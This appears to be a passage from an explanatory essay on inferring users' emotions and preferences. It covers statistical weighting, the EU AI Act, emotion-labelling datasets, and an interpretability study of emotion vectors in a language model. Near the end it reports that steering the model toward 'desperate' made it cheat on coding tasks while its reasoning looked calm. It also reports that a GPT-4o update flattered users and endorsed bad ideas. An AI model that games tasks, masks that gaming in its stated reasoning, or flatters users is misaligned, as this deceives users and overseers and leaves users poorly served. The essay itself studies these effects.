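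The assistant can learn more by acting, much as Luo and colleagues' robot learns from the empty cup. It could restore her old wording and see whether she looks less upset. If she does, she may have disliked either the new wording or being overruled, because restoring the paragraph fixes both. A better test is to offer her a different rewrite and ask before inserting it. If she accepts happily, she probably minded not being asked. The assistant could also ask her what is wrong, though she may be too polite or too cross to say.

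### Learning what one person's scowl means

The assistant could also learn what this woman's scowls mean instead of relying on averages. Suppose that after some of her scowls it asks her to rate the latest edit from −3 (hated it) to +3 (loved it). Across all users, edits that people scowl at average −1. But her ratings for the first four edits she scowled at average +0.5, because she scowls when she is interested. Four ratings are few, so the assistant has to decide how much weight to give them relative to the data from other users.

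Statisticians have a standard answer. Imagine that each person has their own true average, and that these averages vary around the general one with variance τ². Single ratings by the same person vary around her own average with variance σ². If both follow bell curves, the best estimate for her is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (her own average) + (1 − w) × (everyone's average)

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

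Here n is the number of times the assistant has observed her. With n = 4 and σ² = 1, everything depends on how much people differ:

| How much people differ (τ²) | Weight on her own data | Estimated rating after her next scowl | Observations needed for a weight of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17% | −0.75 | 80 |
| 1 | 80% | +0.20 | 4 |

How the assistant should interpret her next scowl depends on how much people differ. If they are much alike, her four ratings are probably a fluke and it should still take the scowl as a sign of dislike, but if they differ a lot, it should take the scowl as a sign that she slightly likes the edit.

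The first row is roughly what proponents of basic emotion theory would expect, and the second is roughly what proponents of constructed emotion would expect, but neither theory gives a value for τ². Display rules could make people differ a good deal even if every emotion is innate, and people who learned the same concepts in the same office might differ very little. A company with many users could estimate τ² from their ratings without deciding between the theories, and the estimate might be small for smiles and large for scowls.

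A constructionist's deeper objection is that the model takes its categories as given. It treats every scowl as the same signal, with one true average meaning that the ratings scatter around. If she scowls with interest at a rewritten argument and with irritation at a changed comma, her average of +0.5 describes neither case. The model would count the difference as random variation, though the assistant needs to learn it. More data would only make the assistant more certain of the average.

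Engineers can answer part of this objection by adding a level to the model, so that it learns separate averages for arguments and for commas but uses the data on each to improve its estimate of the other. This works only if the engineers choose the distinctions that matter to her. They may not think to separate sentences she wrote herself from those she inherited from a colleague. A program could search the data for such groupings, but four scowls are too few to distinguish a real grouping from a chance one.

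### Limits in European law

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. These are the settings where an assistant is most likely to encounter the woman and her report. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which include a person's face, voice and way of typing. In other settings, the Act generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and it requires those who use such systems to tell the people exposed to them.

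The Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, express serious concerns about the science. They note that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary over time. They list the systems' main failings as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", nearly the same terms that Barrett and her colleagues used in their 2019 review of research on faces. Apart from accuracy, the recitals also raise the concern that employers and schools have power over the people they watch, and that a system supposed to read emotions could lead them to treat someone badly.

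The second reason explains the ban's scope better than the first. If a scowl is poor evidence of anger in an office, it is no better in a hospital or a shop, yet the ban exempts medical uses and doesn't extend to customers. It does cover employees, who can't easily refuse a camera their employer has installed. A more accurate system would address the first concern but might make the second worse.

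Cui and colleagues warned of related dangers in 2020. A company could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, and use what it learned to make the messages more persuasive. People who knew a system was adapting to their faces could also change their expressions to manipulate it.

A system like theirs, which turns facial movements directly into an approval score without naming an emotion, may still fall under the ban even if the score is called a "reward", because the recitals list satisfaction as an emotion, along with anger, shame and amusement. They exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. In some cases, an office assistant could lawfully detect that the woman is tired but not that she is annoyed, although a camera may have trouble telling the two apart.

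Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from the content of written text, because that content isn't biometric data. An assistant would probably break the rule if it used her webcam to conclude that she was angry, but not if it drew the same conclusion from her message "fine, do it your way."

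## Inferring preferences from text

A typed message can give the assistant information that a scowl can't. Someone who writes "I'm annoyed that you cut the caveat" has named the emotion, what it is about and who caused it. Most messages are less explicit. *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis* (Bonard and Cortal, 2024) borrows a linguist's distinction between emotions that a writer labels ("I am happy today"), displays ("Ah!") and only suggests ("She gave me a gift"). Readers may need a lot of background to recognise a suggested emotion. "The ship has black sails" is an ordinary remark unless the speaker is Aegeus, the king in Greek legend who took black sails to mean that his son was dead. In "fine, do it your way", the only word with an emotional meaning is "fine", which is positive even though the writer is probably annoyed.

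### From six labels to 27

To build a program that recognises emotion in text, researchers usually collect sentences and ask people to label them. Most older collections used something close to Ekman's six emotions, or ratings of valence and arousal. Joy is the only clearly pleasant emotion among the six, so a program trained on those labels can't tell gratitude from relief. An assistant that confuses the two may conclude that a user liked what it did when the user was only relieved that it stopped.

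Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, labelled 58,009 Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". The team, which included Cowen, chose the categories partly by drawing on his work with Keltner. According to *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025), the team started with 56 candidate categories. At least three people read each comment and could choose several emotions. Two or more readers agreed on at least one label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

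When the team compared two halves of the readers' judgements, as Cowen and Keltner had done with videos, they found 27 separate dimensions, the most the method could have found. Readers can evidently tell the 27 words apart, but this doesn't show that the people who wrote the comments felt 27 kinds of emotion. The readers also saw each comment without knowing who wrote it or which forum it came from. "Great job" would usually be praise in a forum for beginner carpenters but sarcasm in a forum for photographs of failed carpentry.

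Bonard and Cortal match each way of labelling emotion in text to a theory. They trace categories to basic emotion theory, ratings of valence and arousal to constructionism, and ratings of control or suddenness to appraisal theory. Valence and arousal ratings fit Russell's constructionism better than Barrett's, because Barrett would want to know what purpose an episode of anger served and what had happened before it.

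### When readers disagree

*Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes a study in which people wrote about events that had made them feel a particular emotion, and others guessed the emotion. One person wrote, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Most readers thought the writer had felt sad, but the writer had felt proud.

If a researcher keeps only the majority's answer, a program trained on this sentence will learn that it expresses sadness. An alternative is to keep the share of readers who chose each emotion, known as a soft label, which *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) recommends as a way to preserve disagreement. Soft labels still lose information, as Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, show with an example that also works for the funeral. Suppose that three readers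 label the sentence in one of these ways:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed feelings | Sad and proud | Sad | No emotion |
| Rival readings | Sad | Sad | Proud |
| A missing answer | Sad and proud | Sad | Skipped the sentence |

The majority label is "sad" in every row. The soft label is also the same, two-thirds sad and one-third proud, if the researcher counts the skipped sentence as "no emotion". But an assistant should respond differently to the first two rows. It can offer sympathy and praise together if the writer may have felt both emotions, but if readers have rival interpretations, it should first find out which is right.

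Öhman and colleagues studied disagreements among three people labelling emotions in 1,677 short passages from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One person labelled only 184 passages, so much of their apparent disagreement was missing answers. The other two gave the same first label to 42% of passages and shared at least one label on 62%. When one of them chose fear, the other chose anticipation about one and a half times as often as usual. Yet each of them gave both labels to the same passage less often than chance would predict. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation as alternative readings of a passage rather than parts of one mixed feeling.

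People also differed in where they drew the boundaries between emotions. One of the two never combined anger with joy, while the other did so more often than chance would predict. In the GoEmotions data, some readers tended to tick both anger and annoyance where others kept them separate, and this difference remained after Öhman and colleagues adjusted for how many labels each person used overall. A constructionist would expect people to have somewhat different concepts of anger. A basic emotion theorist can reply that people only use the word differently, and we can't tell from labels alone which of them is right.

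### One sentence, three preferences

Suppose a woman types the sentence about her aunt's funeral and asks an assistant to help her write to the family about the day. The assistant could interpret the sentence in three ways. The history in the last row is invented.

| What the assistant uses | What it concludes about her feelings | What it infers that she wants | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual label | She is sad | Comfort, and less to do | Writes about grief and offers to take over the remaining arrangements |
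| An appraisal of the event | She was in control and is proud | Recognition for her work | Mentions what she organised and leaves the arrangements to her |
| Her earlier messages, in which she complained that her brothers left three family funerals to her | She is proud, but tired of doing it alone | For her brothers to take a turn | Asks whether the letter should raise this |

In the study, readers who saw sadness also tended to think the writer had no control over the situation, while those who saw pride tended to think the writer had control. This fits the appraisal reading. "Proud" would therefore have been a better label than "sad", but it can't distinguish between the last two readings. An assistant that knew only that she was proud might praise her warmly, which could lead her brothers to leave the next funeral to her as well.

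Her history can also mislead the assistant. She may have loved this aunt and been glad to do everything herself. It has to decide how much weight to give three earlier complaints, as it did with four earlier scowls.

Appraisals are also hard to extract from text. *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020) introduced the first collection of event descriptions labelled with appraisals and found that appraisals help a program recognise emotions if it can predict the appraisals well. So the program first has to work out how the writer saw the event, which is most of what an observer wants to know.

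### How well do readers understand writers?

Readers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so some researchers have asked the writers. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) collected 7,200 social media posts from the 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland who wrote them. The writers described the event behind each post, what they had felt at the time and what emotion the post expressed. For each of 1,440 posts, three readers then tried to infer the writer's answers.

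Bagdon and colleagues measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a reader misses an emotion or guesses a wrong one. Readers scored 0.57 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.47 when compared with the author. Taking the majority vote of the three readers raised agreement with the author only to 0.48. The gap was widest for joy, where readers scored 0.82 against each other and 0.58 against the author. Readers also described the event more like each other than like the author, so they often seem to have shared a wrong idea of what had happened.

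Readers scored much higher on emotion when they understood the event. They scored 0.61 in the quarter of cases where their descriptions of the event were most like the author's, and 0.34 in the quarter where they were least alike. In about a tenth of the posts, the author's main emotion at the time differed from the main emotion in the post, as it might if a man who was humiliated at work posted a joke about it. Readers did much worse on those posts.

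The results on appraisal are more discouraging for learning preferences. Readers were better at judging whether an event had helped or hindered the author's goals than at many other appraisals. But even when they understood the event well, their judgements of how relevant it was to those goals were typically off by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. A reader may see that a cancelled train was bad for someone without knowing how much the trip mattered to her.

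Readers identify an author's emotions somewhat better when the author is like them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared readers who shared an American author's age group, gender and race with readers who differed in at least two of these. The first group scored 0.32 and the second 0.28, with 27 emotions and "neutral" as the possible labels. Barrett would expect people with similar backgrounds to share more emotion concepts, but a difference this small could also come from familiarity with the author's slang or topic.

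### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

Readers and writers in those studies at least shared a language. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues compared emotion words in 2,474 languages from 20 major language families. They looked for colexification, where a language uses one word for two related ideas. If many languages in a family use the same word for surprise and fear, speakers probably see the two emotions as similar. The researchers mapped these links for each family and compared the maps.

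The maps differed a good deal. Surprise is close to fear in Austronesian languages, which include Malay and Hawaiian, but close to hope and wanting in Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai and Lao. Language families that are geographically close had more similar maps, which the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *The Meaning of Emotion* (2019) links to trade, migration, conquest and common ancestry. But valence and arousal organised the emotion words in every family more strongly than any other factor the researchers tested.

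This is what Russell's minimal universality predicts, and it is a problem for the assumption that "anger" and its dictionary translations name the same thing. But it is evidence about vocabulary. Russian uses one word, *ruka*, for both hand and arm, and Russians can still tell them apart. A basic emotion theorist can say that people everywhere feel the same surprise and fear, but that their languages group these emotions under words differently.

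A system that learns from text has a problem under either theory, because its evidence is the words people use for emotions. It can't even assume that a translated word keeps its valence. Every language family distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant emotions, but "surprise" may be pleasant in some and unpleasant in others. An assistant that learned from English speakers that people enjoy surprises might misread a message translated from a language in which the word for surprise suggests a fright.

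### Do words shape what people see and feel?

Constructionists think that emotion words not only report emotions but also help people learn and use the concepts that emotions are made from. *The role of language in emotion*, a review by constructionists, describes experiments in which people had more trouble perceiving emotion in faces after repeating a word such as "anger" until it lost its meaning. The effect resembles the one seen in the patients with semantic dementia, but it occurred in healthy people and lasted only a moment.

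Learning new words can also change how people perceive faces. Leshin et al. describe an experiment in which people learned nonsense names for chimpanzee facial expressions and then perceived a boundary between expressions that actually changed gradually from one to the other. In *“Grumpy” or “furious”?*, people rated the same face differently depending on whether its label was mild or strong, though only for some emotions.

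Other experiments found no effect. Portch, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Emotional Expressions*, had people say a word aloud just before a face appeared. According to their preliminary results, saying "sad" or "sob" didn't help people notice that a face was sad. Perhaps they didn't need the concept of sadness, since they only had to tell an emotional face from a neutral one.

A study that van Heijst and colleagues describe poses a more serious difficulty for constructionists. American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japanese, Thai or German but not in English. Those who saw a name for the category as feedback did no better than those who didn't. *How Do Emotion Words Impact Children's Emotion Learning?* reports similar evidence. Children learned about a facial expression when they heard that a character "feels annoyed", but not when they heard that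 she "feels wuggy".

These experiments suggest that a familiar word can call up a concept that someone already has. They give less support to the idea that a new word helps people form an emotion concept. This counts against part of Barrett's account of how a girl learns anger, but not decisively, because adults in a laboratory already have many emotion concepts they can combine, and a small child doesn't.

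All of this concerns how people perceive or learn about other people's emotions. Frye and Lindquist, in *Language and emotion concepts in the predictive brain*, also review studies of people's own emotions. In one, adults in an unpleasant state avoided risks more when the idea of fear was available to them than when the idea of anger was. Another followed young children through their parents' reports and found that those who used the word "anger" had more organised episodes of anger, even allowing for age. Constructionists have lacked this kind of evidence. But parents may see clearer anger in a child who can say she is angry, and some children may be ahead of others in both speech and emotion.

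### From Amy's colleges to real writers

Language models learn from more text than anyone could read, so they may pick up many of the associations between words, events and emotions that human readers use. In 2024, Gandhi and colleagues gave their scenarios, such as the one about Amy and her two colleges, to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models agreed with the majority of human participants about as often as individual participants did, and in some conditions more often. Newer models are much more capable, but Amy is fictional, so even they could only match what people think about her.

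Scores are lower when answers are checked against the emotions that writers themselves reported. Li, Zhou and colleagues also tested five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which together scored 0.40, compared with 0.32 for the better group of human readers. The models did better almost entirely because they found more of the emotions that authors reported, about 50% compared with 29%. When a model or one of these readers named an emotion, the author agreed only about 38% of the time. Giving a model the author's age, gender and race helped slightly.

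Bagdon and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads both text and images, without training it for the task. It scored 0.49, about the same as human readers, and was worse than a much simpler trained program at working out appraisals. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. But when the team replaced the posts with the writers' descriptions of the event, the trained program's score rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from what writers leave out of their posts, which even a more capable model can only guess.

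*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests should follow whole conversations, cover different cultures and show why a system failed. It also recommends testing recent models, because results go out of date quickly. Inflection AI funded the paper. The advice is sound, and whole conversations matter especially for preferences, since an assistant that misreads the funeral message can still recover by asking. Testing preference inference would also require asking users whether the system had found out what they wanted.

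### 171 emotion concepts in one model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. Then they ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each piece of text. From these they calculated a vector for each emotion:

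vector for "afraid" = average activity in the stories about being afraid − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories share, such as their narrative form. The team also removed patterns that were prominent in text without emotion. They could then measure how strongly any new text activated the "afraid" vector, or add the vector to the model's activity, which is called steering, and see what changed.

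The vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, pointed in similar directions. The direction in which the vectors differed most correlated with people's ratings of valence (0.81), and the next correlated with their ratings of arousal (0.66). Those two directions accounted for 26% and 15% of the variation among the 171 emotion vectors, so more than half of it lay in other directions. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this structure surprising, since simpler programs that represent words as numbers might show it too.

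The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great because they had taken Tylenol and their pain was gone. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector rose, although the user still claimed to feel great. This helps the model decide how to respond, but a developer who read the vector as a measure of the user's feelings would wrongly conclude that the user was terrified.

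### Whose preferences?

The team also studied how the vectors affect the model's choices. They wrote a list of 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in pairs, and converted its choices into Elo scores. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

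Steering showed that the vectors helped cause the model's choices. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity, the activity's score rose by 212 points on average. That increase would raise an activity's share of wins against an equal rival from half to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points, which would reduce that share from half to about 15%.

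These are the model's preferences, and a user may want something quite different. Suppose the woman at her desk wants 40 footnotes reformatted because her report is due. The task may do little to activate the model's representations of pleasant emotions, but it matters to her. An assistant that recommended whatever activated "blissful" would be following the model's preferences instead of hers. The model does represent its user's emotions to some extent. Its emotional activity at the end of a user's message was only weakly related to its activity just before it replied (a correlation of 0.11), which suggests that it represents the user's emotions separately from those of its reply. Even so, a representation of her annoyance, like her scowl, does not specify what she wants.

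A model's words can also be a poor guide to what causes them. Steering the model toward "desperate" made it cheat more on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical while it cheated. Anthropic adds that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

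The model acquired concepts of 171 emotions from text without an amygdala, facial muscles or ancestors who ran from predators. Human writing therefore contains enough information to learn these concepts, just as someone who has never tasted wine can learn from books which wines are sweet. The study doesn't show that humans acquire emotions in the same way, as a constructionist might claim, because the people who wrote the text already had emotions and would have written about fear whether they had inherited it or learned it. The model also lacks a body, which is central to emotion in Barrett's theory. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains.

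### Approval taken for value

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained that it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Early tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

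A thumbs-up is a preference in the economist's sense, and it probably reflects real pleasure too. But it records how someone feels about a reply a few seconds after reading it. Suppose 70% of people approve when an assistant praises their report and 40% approve when it lists the report's faults. A system trained only on approval will learn to praise, even if all of them would say a month later that they'd rather have known about the faults.

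The flattered users really were pleased, so better emotion recognition wouldn't have helped. The mistake was the linking assumption that a person's pleasure at a reply is evidence that the reply served what they cared about. The woman at her desk might enjoy hearing that her opening paragraph is brilliant but care most that her readers understand it.

### Naming a feeling can change it

An assistant that is unsure how someone feels can check by offering a guess, such as "You seem angry that I overruled you," but hearing the guess may change how the person feels.

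Frye and Lindquist review studies of affect labelling, in which people put a word such as "anger" or "fear" to an emotional picture or to their own experience. Doing so reduced amygdala activity, sweating and the strength of people's reactions. The studies show that naming an emotion can calm people, but provide less evidence about whether it changes which emotion they have. In other research, however, people who had named an unpleasant feeling found it harder to change by thinking about the situation differently or by accepting it mindfully. Frye and Lindquist suggest that the name may have made the feeling more definite.

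Either effect could mislead the assistant. If the woman calms down when it names her anger, it may conclude that she doesn't much mind being overruled, and overrule her again. If she had been only vaguely irritated, the suggestion might lead her to decide that she is angry about being overruled. She would then agree with the assistant, which would take this as confirmation. A constructionist would say that the assistant had helped to create her anger, while a basic emotion theorist could say that it had only persuaded her to describe her irritation as anger. On either account, her answer is weaker evidence of what she wanted before the assistant spoke. If people construct some preferences when someone asks about them, the question may also have changed what she wants.

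In affect-labelling studies, people usually label their own emotions, so the effect may be different when a machine supplies the label. A company could test this by having its assistant name the apparent emotion for a randomly chosen half of its users and ask the other half only what they would like changed. If the first group restricted the assistant's editing more often, naming the emotion probably contributed. Until someone runs this test, the assistant would learn more by asking "What would you like me to do differently?" before naming the user's emotion.
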